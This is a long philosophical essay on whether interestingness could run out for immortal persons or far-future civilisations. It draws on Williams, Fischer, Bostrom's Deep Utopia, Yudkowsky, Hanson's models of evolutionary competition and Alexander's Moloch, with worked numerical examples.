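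In his interview with Tablet magazine on 1 December 2026, Musk relied less on interest. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports him as saying that digital minds might prove fragile, and that humans, who are hardy in the Earth's environment, could serve as a safeguard if those minds failed. This argument from usefulness, like useful curiosity, holds only as long as the use lasts. A machine that built a sturdier backup would no longer need a human one. According to 虎嗅网, he also suggested that developers could give artificial intelligence the goal of maximising humanity's freedom of action as a whole. If they succeeded, the machine would have a reason to protect people even if it found them boring.

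## Whether interest runs out

If a thing is interesting only while someone can still learn from it, everything a person learns leaves them with less to be interested in. This hardly matters in a life of eighty years, because people die long before they run out of things to learn. It could matter a great deal to someone who lives for a million years, or to a civilisation that lasts for a billion.

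### An endless life

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that living forever would be intolerable. His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek about a singer, Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir of life. By Williams's count she is 342 and has been 42 for 300 years. She is bored and cold, and thinks that singing and silence are the same in the end, so she refuses another dose and dies.

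Williams thought Makropulos had run out of categorical desires, the desires that give a person a reason to go on living, because everything that could make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her. Someone who assumes she will be alive tomorrow can want painkillers for that day without wanting to be alive. But if she wants to finish a symphony, she has a reason to stay alive.

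Tanyi (2013) restates the argument as a dilemma about an immortal person's character. If her character stays the same, only certain kinds of thing can matter to her, and in endless time she will have had them all. If it keeps changing, new things can matter to her, but eventually the person who enjoys them will share none of her present concerns, so it is unclear why she should look forward to that person's life as her own.

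John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures exhaust themselves. A woman who climbs a mountain to prove that she can has no reason to prove it again. But good meals, music and sex stay enjoyable as long as people space them out, a condition that Against Professional Philosophy (2020) stresses in its summary of Fischer's paper. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) quotes the philosopher Corliss Lamont as saying that he still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years.

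Water stays enjoyable because thirst returns, but a reader who learns who committed the murder in a detective novel can't go back to not knowing. Repeatable pleasures may therefore give an immortal a reason to stay alive without keeping her interested. That reason is all Fischer needs to answer Williams, though he accepts that a life of regular pleasures could leave out much of what people care about.

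Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also defend longer-lasting interests. They think people who expect immortals to get bored imagine life as a library with a large but finite number of books. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, for example, pictures someone who has seen billions of great works of art and finds that unfamiliar ones no longer engage him in a new way. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people keep writing novels, and that a reader who has lived a little longer can find new things in an old one. They add that nobody would say of friends, "I've gotten what there is to get out of them", because friends are not a source of information.

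Their best examples of projects that never end are less comforting: curing cancer, malaria, schizophrenia and a dozen other illnesses. They doubt that anyone will cure all of these before new ones appear. If they are right, medical researchers will always have interesting work, but only because other people will always be ill. Patients would be better off in the solved world that Bostrom describes, where this source of interest would run out.

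A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, on which some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. How bad the bet is depends on whether an immortal person can choose to die. Makropulos could stop taking the elixir, so she risked only some dull years, while someone who could never die would risk an eternity of them.

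A realistic extended life would also be much shorter than forever. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that people immune to ageing and disease would live 5,775 years on average before dying in an accident. At that accident rate, only about one person in 33 million would reach 100,000. Minds that run as software and keep backups could last far longer, so running out of interest is a more serious problem for them.

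### Insights, tea and games

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom takes the shortage of insights more seriously than Fischer does. If other people have already had all the ideas, he expects each extra year of life to bring less interestingness, starting quite soon. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes his joke that his lectures will probably give his students less interestingness than the toy xylophone they got when they turned one.

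The joke depends on measuring novelty against what a person already knows. Suppose that each year teaches someone the same amount, and that a year's interestingness is the amount it teaches divided by everything learned by the end of that year. The first year scores 1, the second a half and the fiftieth one fiftieth. A life of eighty years then scores about 5.0, and nearly half of that comes in the first six years. A life of a million years scores only about 14.4. On these assumptions interest never quite runs out, since the total can grow past any limit, but later years add extremely little.

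Adults fare better by other measures. Bostrom tells his students that the greater sophistication of what they now understand may compensate them. A graduate student who learns one theorem may expand her knowledge by only a small percentage, yet learn something more interesting than anything a baby knows.

Bostrom also suggests that people could rely on things that do not depend on insight, such as tea. A cup on a 200th birthday may be as good as one a century earlier. But he credits the tea with enjoyment value, whereas Shakespeare loses interestingness after decades of study, so tea can keep a long life pleasant after it has stopped being interesting.

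Games might supply interest as well as enjoyment. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom describes the goals of games as artificial purpose. Golfers, for example, choose the goal of getting a ball into 18 holes using only a club. People could keep inventing such goals after machines had taken over all the useful work.

According to the Astral Codex Ten review, sport would probably not stay exciting in a world that understood it completely. If scientists could calculate exactly how much a weightlifter would lift next year from her genes and training, a contest would mostly show who had missed a training session. A football match would be harder to predict, because of things like gusts of wind, but spectators would still know each team's exact chances. The review raises the possibility that people could restore the uncertainty by going somewhere that erased what they knew, or by spending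 a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of their former lives.

Forgetting would be an easy way to keep interest from running out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes the suggestion that immortals could recycle their categorical desires, because after long enough they would forget having satisfied them. If our naturalist lived for sixty years, discovered how species arise, forgot everything and began again, 1,000 times over, she would be fascinated every time. Her life would be the repeated world arranged in sequence, with one person living all the copies. Anyone who thinks the repeated world lacks something should therefore think her 60,000 years lack it too, and anyone who is content with those years has less reason to object to the copies.

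### A peak and a long decline

A civilisation can forget too, but it has libraries to prevent this, and each discovery happens for the first time only once. On page 265 of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom writes, "Objective interestingness will probably peak around the development of machine superintelligence." He is forecasting how interesting the situation will be, not how interested anyone will feel. He thinks interestingness might stay at record levels for a decade or so, depending on how quickly the machines improve, and then fall gradually to far below its level in even the stagnant periods of human history.

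His reason is that machines may by then have made the most important discoveries. His argument works only if important discoveries are limited in number and fairly easy for a superintelligence to make, and if the interestingness of a period depends mainly on what people or machines discover during it, not on how much they already understand.

Suppose that 1,000 important discoveries remain, and that each year people without a superintelligence would make 1% of those remaining, while a superintelligence would make 30%. People would make 10 discoveries in the first year. The superintelligence would make 300 in its first year, about 12 in its tenth and fewer than one in its twentieth. These numbers are invented, but the early peak and rapid decline match the pattern Bostrom predicts. A faster superintelligence would make the peak higher and shorter.

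The decline depends on the stock of possible discoveries not being replenished. If 10 new important discoveries became possible each year, because of new art, new societies or earlier discoveries, the superintelligence would eventually settle at 10 a year, as many as people would have made in the year it arrived. The forecast therefore depends on how many important discoveries remain and whether more keep becoming possible, since the machines' intelligence affects only how quickly they are made.

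Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin concede that the library metaphor may fit fundamental truths, since physicists might one day complete a theory of everything and other scientists might complete the basic theories of their own fields. They argue that people would still find it interesting to apply these truths to social, environmental and medical problems. But a superintelligence that could finish physics could probably work out many of the applications too.

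### New facts and important facts

One reviewer of *Deep Utopia* thinks the forecast is plainly false, because every idea combines earlier ones and the possible combinations multiply faster than anyone could try them. Twenty ideas can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of any size, and each further idea doubles the number of groups. The reviewer adds that the only way to learn what some processes will do is to run them. This is true in general of Conway's Game of Life, even though its rules are simple, and it may be true of evolution and culture as well. A civilisation that knew all the laws of nature could therefore still be surprised by what happens.

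These are good reasons to think that novelty has no end, but Bostrom can accept them because he claims only that the most *important* discoveries may come early. Most of the million groups of ideas have as little promise as a teapot combined with a hedge trimmer. Predicting every gust of wind on a lifeless planet would require something like a full simulation of it, but hardly anyone would find the details interesting.

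Endless novelty can add up to a limited amount of importance. If each discovery mattered half as much as the one before, infinitely many discoveries would matter no more than twice as much as the first. If their importance shrank slowly enough, as interestingness does in the xylophone example, the total would grow without limit. The dispute is about how fast the importance of new ideas falls, which the reviewer's argument about their number does not address.

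History gives some support to each side. Combining existing ideas has sometimes mattered enormously, as when printers joined movable type to a screw press like those used for wine, and nobody could have predicted the consequences from the parts. But no biologist can discover natural selection again. New ideas may also become less important even if they don't run out. A new way to store grain matters because people might starve. In a world without hunger, an equally ingenious idea would change nothing, and could be important only as something to understand.

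Bostrom considers a middle position, in which scientists and artists give up hoping for timeless truths and represent patterns that keep changing. This would give them a better chance of never running out of material. But he thinks other minds would be far better than humans at finding such patterns, so people might have no part in discovering them even if the supply lasted forever. Technology could even make learning unnecessary. Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* mentions Bostrom's idea of a machine that edits new knowledge and skills directly into the brain, which could let someone know all of chemistry without the experience of learning it.

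### Larger minds and larger problems

Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* begins with the opposite worry, that intelligence might make boredom worse. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover that a sequence of moves can work as a single tool that swaps a few pieces and leaves the others in place. Solving the cube a second time teaches less, and a larger or four-dimensional one probably won't teach anything as basic. Learning is fun, he says, "but it uses up fun". By this reasoning, clever people should run out of fun sooner because they learn faster, and the cure would be to become stupid enough to find every table leg a new challenge.

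Yudkowsky answers that a chimpanzee cannot enjoy a Rubik's Cube at all. For any mind, the problems worth attempting are those between the trivial and the impossible. As a mind learns, some problems become too easy to be interesting, but others that used to be hopeless become merely very hard. Someone who has solved the cube is better placed to invent group theory, the mathematics of operations like its moves. If the mind also becomes larger or better designed, it can have insights that no amount of study would have given it before. Yudkowsky calls the whole supply of worthwhile problems Fun Space, and thinks it grows much faster than the mind does.

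The number of problems that a mind of size *N* can represent grows roughly as 2ᴺ. Most of them are worthless, but Yudkowsky thinks that even *N*² worthwhile ones would be more than anyone could get through before moving on to a larger mind. Whether this is true depends on how fast the mind learns. If it gets through *N* worthwhile problems a year, *N*² of them last *N* years, so a larger mind stays interested for longer. If it gets through *N*³ a year, they last 1/*N* years, and a mind twice as large runs out in half the time. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that larger minds have more to learn, but he says little about how quickly they would learn it.

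Yudkowsky also looks for evidence that deep insights never end, and finds some in the Busy Beaver function. This function gives the largest number of steps that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, can run before stopping, given its number of internal states. The values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The value for five states, 47,176,870, was a conjecture when Yudkowsky wrote, and mathematicians proved it in 2024. No single program can calculate the value for every number of states. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest an infinite series of insights that nobody could derive from the earlier ones or from any general summary.

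He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive, and admits that the odd behaviour of ever larger Turing machines might not make for an exciting life. One commenter asked what use it would be to solve the problem for 254 states. Another could not see why the *n*th irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than the *n*th table leg. Both found a gap that the argument from recombining ideas also has. A mathematical guarantee that there will always be something new to learn doesn't show that anyone should care about learning it.

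Growth also brings back Williams's dilemma. A person who escapes boredom by becoming a much larger mind may end up with concerns that mean nothing to her now, and Williams would ask why she should count that as her own survival. But a six-year-old can't imagine what will matter to her at forty, and few people think she should refuse to grow up. The dilemma is much weaker if each change grows out of the last and the person would endorse it at the time. It still has some force if the mind she becomes remembers her present life only as well as an adult remembers being two.

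### What is missing from the table legs

Yudkowsky finds Peer's life "utterly horrifying". Egan's passage begins with the warehouse of table legs, but also describes Peer's earlier vocations. He studied the brain for sixty-seven years and came to understand consciousness to his own satisfaction. He wrote more than 300 comic operas in three languages, and staged most of them with puppets as performers and audience. Then he proved new results in group theory that no other mathematician would ever hear about. A program he calls his exoself changes his vocation at random intervals, and each vocation has delighted him.

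Yudkowsky thinks this shows someone who has run out of anything better than table legs. A commenter disagreed, because the exoself picks tasks at random and may have picked an easy one after several hard ones. The text supports the commenter, so Peer's life is poor evidence that interest runs out. It is a better test of what an interesting life needs, because it contains more variety and learning than almost any human life.

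Peer has nothing to learn while he carves table legs, but that can't be the only problem. A carpenter may make table legs for forty years and learn little after the first ten, and nobody finds her life horrifying. The legs she makes, though, become parts of tables that people eat at. One commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he wouldn't carve even four legs so that he could make a table, but Peer has carved more than 160,000 without making one. The carpenter's pleasure also depends on the wood and the work, whereas Peer's exoself could have made him enjoy tic-tac-toe just as much.

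Peer learned a great deal from his earlier vocations, but they too lack something, because they don't build on each other and he shares them with no one. What he found out about consciousness does not shape his operas, and neither leads to the group theory. No one hears the operas or uses the proofs. Each period would be a good start to something, but then the exoself switches him to something unrelated. If he had chosen each project because of what he discovered in the last one, and had shown the results to somebody, the same list of activities would be much more attractive, and even the table legs might be a welcome rest.

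### Rewarding growth

A 2026 LessWrong essay, written partly as a joke, tries to put concerns like these into one formula for a good future. The formula counts every joy but gives less weight to repeats of the same kind. It rewards a civilisation for expanding its capacity for new kinds of fun, so that it doesn't enjoy everything it can at the start and then coast. It also penalises any life that is a long decline. The author compares the good things that physics allows to a glass of fixed size, and judges a future by how much of the glass it fills.

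Rewarding growth partly answers Bostrom's forecast, since a civilisation that followed the formula would keep looking for new things to enjoy after the great discoveries were over. But growth is a strange thing to value in itself. Suppose one civilisation begins with 10 kinds of enjoyment and reaches 50, while another begins with 100 and reaches 110. The first grows more, but the second is richer throughout. A planner who cared too much about growth might hold people back now so that they could improve later. And if the glass really has a fixed size, growth must stop when it is full, so rewarding growth can only delay the end of novelty.

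A more serious weakness appears if an adversary controls the rule for deciding when two experiences are the same. With a coarse rule, a few masterpieces would use up all the novelty, and the formula would favour leaving most of the universe empty. With a very fine rule, the best plan would be to fill the universe with barely good lives that differed only trivially. A badly constructed rule could even count the same three experiences as new each time they recurred. Whether interest ever runs out therefore depends partly on the rule.

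Bostrom's treatment of art has the same difficulty. He is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust the possible works of art, but suggests that people could change their standards of interestingness a little whenever they ran short, and learn to notice finer differences. Wine tasters get more out of wine by doing something like this. But people who took this far enough would be using Peer's method, and finding interest in small differences between the grain of one table leg and the next.

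To prevent abuse, the LessWrong author proposes comparing each experience with everything that came before it, which rules out the trick with the three recurring experiences. He also proposes valuing the development of a lasting mind rather than separate experiences. The ten-thousandth child who learns to read then counts in full, because she has developed as much as the first one did. This second proposal fits what seems wrong with Peer's life, but it gives up much of the variety claim, because each copied naturalist develops just as much as the original.

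### The village and the kaleidoscope

Whether a life is interesting also depends on what surrounds it. A woman who plays the fiddle well can be the best musician in a village of 200 people, and the village would be noticeably duller without her. Among a trillion people, she is one of billions who play as well, and nobody surveying them all would notice if she stopped. With 200 pastimes, each of the 200 villagers can be the best at one, but a trillion people who all compared themselves with one another would need a trillion pastimes for that.

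A large civilisation could avoid this by dividing itself into villages. A trillion people would make five billion villages, each with its own best fiddler. Many more people would then have a distinctive part to play, but the civilisation as a whole would be no more varied, since it would have five billion rather similar fiddlers. The arrangement need not depend on keeping the villagers ignorant of each other, because a fiddler who knows that others play better elsewhere can still be right that her village dances to her playing.

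Judging our lives on a smaller scale may protect interest better than it protects usefulness. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom says that people take pride in contributing to society or in benefiting their families, and that machines could threaten even the family role by becoming better company. A machine could also tell a child more exciting stories than her grandmother can, but the story of how her grandmother left home at sixteen interests the child partly because it is about her grandmother.

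Bostrom applies a similar thought to a civilisation that can develop no further. He says life there could be "like a living kaleidoscope", in which fixed rules keep producing new patterns, so we shouldn't picture it as tedious. A kaleidoscope with 20 pieces of glass, each of which can take 10 positions, has 10²⁰ patterns, enough to show a different one every second for three trillion years. But most people lose interest in a kaleidoscope after ten minutes, because by then they know what kind of patterns it makes.

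The same thing can look new at one level of description and repetitive at another, as with Yudkowsky's chess program, so Bostrom needs to do more than find one level at which the kaleidoscope keeps changing. The Bayesian Investor's *Book Review* says the book's pages on interestingness convinced the reviewer that he was confused about which kind of interestingness he values, and the choice of level may partly explain his confusion.

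The claim that people should have interested lives concerns life at the scale on which they act and care about what happens. A farmer in twelfth-century France made no scientific discoveries and probably heard of none, so by the standard of Bostrom's forecast her world was close to stagnant. She could still be absorbed by a courtship, a lawsuit over a field or the arrival of a peculiar new priest. Her descendants long after the peak could be absorbed by the same kinds of events. Those events would not satisfy someone who wants the world itself to keep yielding discoveries as deep as natural selection.

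## Interest against efficiency and fitness

Interest could disappear even while plenty of interesting things remained, because the beings who feel it could lose out to beings who don't. Fitness is success at surviving and multiplying, and what multiplies fastest isn't necessarily interesting. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the RNA of a virus in a test tube with everything needed to copy it. They repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube, allowing less and less time for copying. Only copying speed mattered in the tubes, and shorter molecules are copied faster. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83% of its original length and was no longer infectious.

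### All work and no fun

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asks whether competition could strip down human life in a similar way. He begins with what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution because it has led from single cells to minds, language and science. He replies that this record may be partly luck, and that a good trend can end. Only a lineage that did well enough to produce observers could look back on its record.

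His first scenario starts with people who live as software. They can copy themselves quickly, so a trait that helps a mind earn a living can spread much faster than any gene. A mind that needs to do its accounts buys arithmetic from a firm, and so has no reason to know any. Later it buys language from another firm, and finally it hires a service to make its personal decisions. Each purchase makes the buyer a little more efficient, and minds that insist on doing their own thinking fall behind. Eventually only a network of specialised modules trading with one another remains. The network might be more intricate than anything that exists today, yet contain nobody whose life could go well or badly.

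This outcome depends on whether consciousness is useful. If only a conscious mind can think flexibly, competition will preserve consciousness for the same reason it preserves memory. Bostrom's argument requires only that competition might not preserve consciousness, and nobody knows enough about consciousness to rule that out.

In his second scenario, the workers are conscious but have no time for jokes, games, art, friendship or conversation. These activities helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, but the fittest way to live in the future might be constant repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. In that case, minds that spend everything on growth would outcompete and replace minds that spend resources on play.

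### A small difference in growth

The playful minds can lose even if play costs them very little. Imagine two lineages of equal size, one of which puts everything into growth and grows by 2.00% a year. The other spends a little on art and conversation and grows by 1.98%. The gap between them widens as follows:

| Years | Size of the working lineage compared with the playful one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 times |
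| 1,000 | 1.2 times |
| 10,000 | 7.1 times |
| 100,000 | about 330 million times |

Nobody would notice the difference in the first hundred years. After 10,000 years the playful lineage has about an eighth of the total, and after 100,000 years it has almost none.

Bostrom distinguishes losing a competition by dying out from losing it by having a smaller share. In the second case, the playful lineage grows throughout, and there are more artists at the end than at the beginning. This might satisfy people who care how many interested lives there are, but it won't satisfy those who care what the world is mostly like, or those who think every star used for drudgery could have supported something better.

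The example makes three assumptions: there is unlimited room, nobody restrains the competition, and the playful lineage gets nothing back for what it spends.

Unlimited room is the easiest assumption to reject. A lineage that started with one kilogram of material and grew by 2% a year would outweigh all the ordinary matter in the observable universe after about 6,200 years. Light would cross only a small part of the galaxy in that time, so growth at this rate must stop within a few thousand years. By then the working lineage would be only about 3.4 times as large as the playful one. The playful lineage would still hold nearly a quarter of the total, but only because play slows its growth so little. A lineage that gave up half its growth for leisure, and so grew by 1% a year, would be less than 1/10²⁶ the size of the working one.

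The workers' and artists' shares can still change after growth stops. If the workers can take resources from the artists, they will keep gaining ground. If defence takes fewer resources than attack, each lineage can keep what it has. The end of growth therefore helps the artists only if their property is secure.

### The race to the frontier

Robin Hanson has studied what happens when civilisations compete for territory instead of compounding in one place. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he assumes that nothing travels faster than light and argues that a selection effect may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. His longer account, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), is set about a million years ahead, when technology has almost stopped improving and nearly everyone has the same technology. Useful resources lie in "oases" such as stars, separated by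 near-empty space. A colony grows at one oasis and sends seeds towards others. Most seeds fail, and on average only one per colony founds a new colony.

In Hanson's forecast, colonists who expand more slowly than the fastest workable speed fall behind, so those at the leading edge all use nearly the same strategy. They choose similar oases, stay for similar lengths of time and launch similar seeds. They spend little on luxuries, because those resources could go into growth or travel, and they don't care what state they leave an oasis in. This uniformity would arise without anyone planning it, unlike the monoculture that worries MacAskill. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

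Hanson says frontier colonists can still find "value, nobility, and happiness", and that they might obsess over tiny differences in strategy that we would hardly notice. Colonists could therefore find their lives interesting without their lives varying much. A colonist who spends a century working out how to launch a seed slightly faster may be as absorbed as the naturalist, even if a million near-copies are doing the same work.

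Life behind the frontier is less uniform in Hanson's model. Late arrivals find the best oases occupied and must use poorer ones, so they travel more slowly and spend more on watching and fighting one another. He suggests that equivalents of parasites and predators could live off the colonization process. Some settled descendants might build huge mansions or sculpt clouds of gas, though his analysis is not about them. In a mailing-list discussion of the earlier paper, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders and leave the interiors largely untouched. Hanson (1998) replied that he doubted they would stay untouched for long, but that somebody would have to work out a model.

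The number of generations also matters. Hanson's colonists advance in short hops, and the slow can be selected out at each one. *Space races*, an analysis of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, compares his model with one in which probes travel much further at a time. Settlement then takes few generations, so competition within the civilisation might shape it differently.

A lineage that loves play could also postpone it. Its colonists could race as hard as anyone while there were empty galaxies to reach, then use what they had claimed for art and conversation. Carrying the instructions to do this might slow them slightly. But if the delay were one part in a million, they would be only 10,000 light-years behind, a tenth of the width of the Milky Way, after a journey of ten billion light-years. Because the universe is expanding, colonists can reach only a limited region, so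 the race must end before such a small disadvantage becomes decisive. Hanson's own assumptions also support this strategy, since he thinks established colonies can defend themselves with far fewer resources than invaders would need.

A plan to race first and stop later would be hard to keep. Over billions of years, every colony would have opportunities to drop the plan, and a colony that dropped it would lose nothing in the race. Software can check its copies for errors far better than animals can, so a fixed instruction to stop might survive. But an instruction that colonists could never reconsider would restrict them as much as a permanent taste for novelty, and colonists who could reconsider it might decide that they liked racing.

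### What evolved minds would value

Hanson expects something like that second outcome. He argues in *On Evolved Values* that natural selection has only ever favored having more descendants in the long run, but has given humans a muddle of habits and desires that only roughly serve that goal. A mind that understood the goal directly could work out how to serve it even in surroundings its ancestors never met. Hanson predicts that, with enough further selection, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

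He thinks the prediction applies to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and that laws and customs won't prevent it. If a mob punishes anyone who breaks its norms, selection will favour those who please the mob, but they will do so as a means of having descendants. Our descendants could therefore still behave as though they were interested in things. If everyone had to compose music to gain permission to reproduce, there would be plenty of music, but perhaps everyone would stop composing once they had permission.

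Hanson also warns against mistaking the spread of a habit for success. People might get the whole world to wear more purple, but if promoting purple leaves them with fewer successors than their rivals, purple will eventually decline with them. Similarly, a generation that loves variety could fill its cities with unusual art and still make such art rarer in the long run if the artists and their followers left too few successors.

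He later softened the forecast. In *More On Evolved Values*, he notes that agents form coalitions to promote their long-term influence, and gain by advertising different values to show which coalition they belong to. Treating something as sacred has been a reliable way to do this. Evolved values may therefore be closer to human ones than he had first thought. This revision supports variety more than interest, since a coalition only needs to be recognisably different from others, and what it holds sacred could be dull.

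### When play pays for itself

So far play has only slowed growth, but it often has benefits too. Many traits and habits that use up resources are signals of ability. A peacock with a heavy tail has shown that it can find food and escape predators despite the tail, which a weaker bird couldn't fake. Similarly, a lawyer who is funny at dinner after a fourteen-hour day shows that she has ability to spare. Play can also lead to discoveries, as when games of chance gave seventeenth-century mathematicians the first problems in probability theory. If these benefits raised the second lineage's growth rate from 1.98% to 2.01%, that lineage would be about 18,000 times larger than the working lineage after 100,000 years.

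Bostrom considers costly signals in the 2004 paper and doubts that they will preserve the activities people value. Display is useful when there is no easier way to check someone's abilities. A bank deciding on a loan already prefers to see the applicant's accounts rather than an expensive watch. Minds that run as software might let an auditor inspect their code or test a copy of them, and then they would not need humor to show their abilities. Any signals that remained might be pure waste, such as destroying valuable goods in public.

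Useful play also shares a weakness with the curiosity of Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser. A lineage that values games only for the discoveries they lead to should give them up when the discoveries stop.

### How competition makes variety

Competition can preserve variety. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types, which Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described in 1996. Orange-throated males hold large territories and overpower blue males. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. Yellow males look like females and slip into the orange males' territories, which are too large to watch. When one type becomes common, the type that beats it gains an advantage, so all three persist. Differences in habitat and food also support variety, and arms races between hosts and parasites keep both sides changing. Hanson assumes that technology no longer improves,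 which would remove some of this variety because an arms race needs new weapons.

The Panglossian view depends on the stronger claim that selection generally tends to make life more complex. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted this in *Full House* (1996). Life began about as simple as it could be, so it could only spread out towards greater complexity. Even if change was equally likely in both directions, the most complex organisms would become more complex over time while most organisms stayed simple, and bacteria still outnumber everything else. Lineages also become simpler when that makes them fitter, as when tapeworms lost their guts and some cave fish lost their eyes.

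Even if Gould was wrong, complexity wouldn't resolve Bostrom's concern. The network of unconscious modules he describes is extremely complex and might contain more kinds of things than all the ecosystems on Earth. It could satisfy the claim about variety while completely failing the claim about interested lives.

### Rats who gave up art

Competition can also make everyone worse off by their own standards. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) collects examples of what he calls multipolar traps, in which people competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing another thing they value. Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody has an advantage. He uses the name Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, because the results look like the work of an evil will although nobody wants them.

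In one of his examples, rats arrive on an empty island with plenty of food and spend their free time making art. After a few generations there are as many rats as the island can feed. One group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and its numbers grow at the others' expense. Other groups have to do the same or die out. In the end no rats make art, and they are as hungry as before because there are more of them.

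*Moloch Hasn't Won*, in which Zvi summarizes Alexander's list, includes another example of why good intentions may not be enough. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Waste from one farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. But if a single owner switches off his filter, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. Every owner has the same temptation, and if they all switch off their filters, they all earn nothing.

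*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that this picture is too pessimistic and suggests that niceness can triumph if people are even slightly unselfish, say 95% selfish instead of 100%. In the lake example, a little unselfishness can achieve much more through enforcement than through individual restraint. An owner who gave other people's losses 5% of the weight of his own would count the harm from his waste as about $50 a month, much less than the $299 he gains, so he would still switch off his filter. But if each of the other 999 owners gave up $1 a month to help enforce a $999 fine, he would lose money by cheating.

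The rats could escape by the same means if they agreed to limit their numbers and could make everyone comply, since a single group that refused would ruin the agreement. Alexander gives several reasons why the real world isn't already as bad as the rats' island. People sometimes have more resources than they need. Their bodies limit what they can sacrifice, since even the harshest employer has to let workers sleep. Competition for customers or votes sometimes gives people what they want, and governments can stop some of the worst competition. He fears that technology will remove the first two protections and weaken the third. He hopes for what he calls a Gardener, a power strong enough to stop the competition and devoted to human values, probably a superintelligence.

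### Who could stop the race

The rats' story has a close human parallel. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farmland could feed more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, and almost nobody would have chosen the result. Assadi calls a future that arises this way an evolutionary future. He doesn't define such futures as bad, and later generations did get cities and libraries from the shift to farming.

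He describes three things that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Several powers could agree to ban them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. If each has an even chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have failed, that minimum is one in eight.

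Modern life can make these pressures look weaker than they are. Assadi mentions countries that have restricted nuclear power for decades, apparently at a cost to their economies. Hanson calls the present a "dream time", when people are rich enough to afford what he regards as unadaptive behaviour. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes his suggestion that our descendants may remember how history depended on a few choices about coordination. Assadi expects selection to strengthen again if populations grow until people are poor, or if technology stops changing long enough for the most competitive practices to spread everywhere.

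In the growth example, a tax of only a hundredth of the working lineage's growth would lower its growth rate to 1.98% and keep the two lineages equal forever. Bostrom proposes a similar policy, one that changes which traits succeed instead of trying to stop unwelcome minds from ever appearing. But the tax has to reach everyone and never lapse. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, could guarantee this. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a machine, or a set of rules strong enough to enforce themselves.

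Hanson thinks there is a deadline for agreeing on rules for colonists. While the region around Earth is still growing and improving its technology quickly, it can overtake colonists who break the rules. As its progress slows, colonists who left fast enough are beyond the reach of its threats and rewards, and no later agreement can bind them.

Coordination can also reduce variety. In Hanson's extreme example, a central government keeps the peace by keeping all colonists' personalities nearly the same for a million years. The frontier would then be as uniform as unrestrained competition might have made it, though people would at least have chosen the pattern. Hanson thinks that stopping evolution altogether would risk a civilisation that slowly rots while clinging to its old values, and he considers that risk too great. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) reports his related view that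 today's single world culture is a historical anomaly, since separate civilisations used to exist side by side. A tax on one advantage threatens variety much less than a standard personality does, but it still requires an institution powerful enough to impose such a personality if its officials change their minds.

### Whether winning is what matters

All these proposals assume that a future of tireless workers would be a loss, which some people deny. Effective accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible. In a founding statement from 2022, the movement urged people to work with what it calls a thermodynamic bias towards civilisations that capture ever more energy. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes one of the movement's websites: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." He also quotes a report that the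 Google cofounder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Page's remark doesn't commit him to the view that whatever wins is good, because someone can deny that humans are special and still care a great deal what replaces them.

On the strongest version of the view, the future should contain whatever grows or survives, simply because it does. This is attractive partly because anything else of value has to survive to exist, and a beautiful civilisation that vanishes in a century leaves the universe to others. Selection also produced every mind that has cared about art, so it may seem ungrateful to reject its next results. Hunter-gatherers might have been horrified by us, and our horror at the workers could be just as parochial. Finally, survival is a matter of fact, so it seems to offer the objective standard that interestingness lacks.

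Fitness explains why a thing exists without showing that the thing is good. Smallpox was extremely successful for thousands of years, and nobody thinks this was a reason to leave it alone. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore criticised Herbert Spencer for treating "more evolved" as though it meant "better". A defender can reply that Moore's argument proves too much, since one can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, just as one can ask whether fitness is. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the question alone refutes the view, but it doesn't answer the smallpox example. Most people find something to value in pleasure when they consider it on its own, and they usually don't when they consider mere multiplication.

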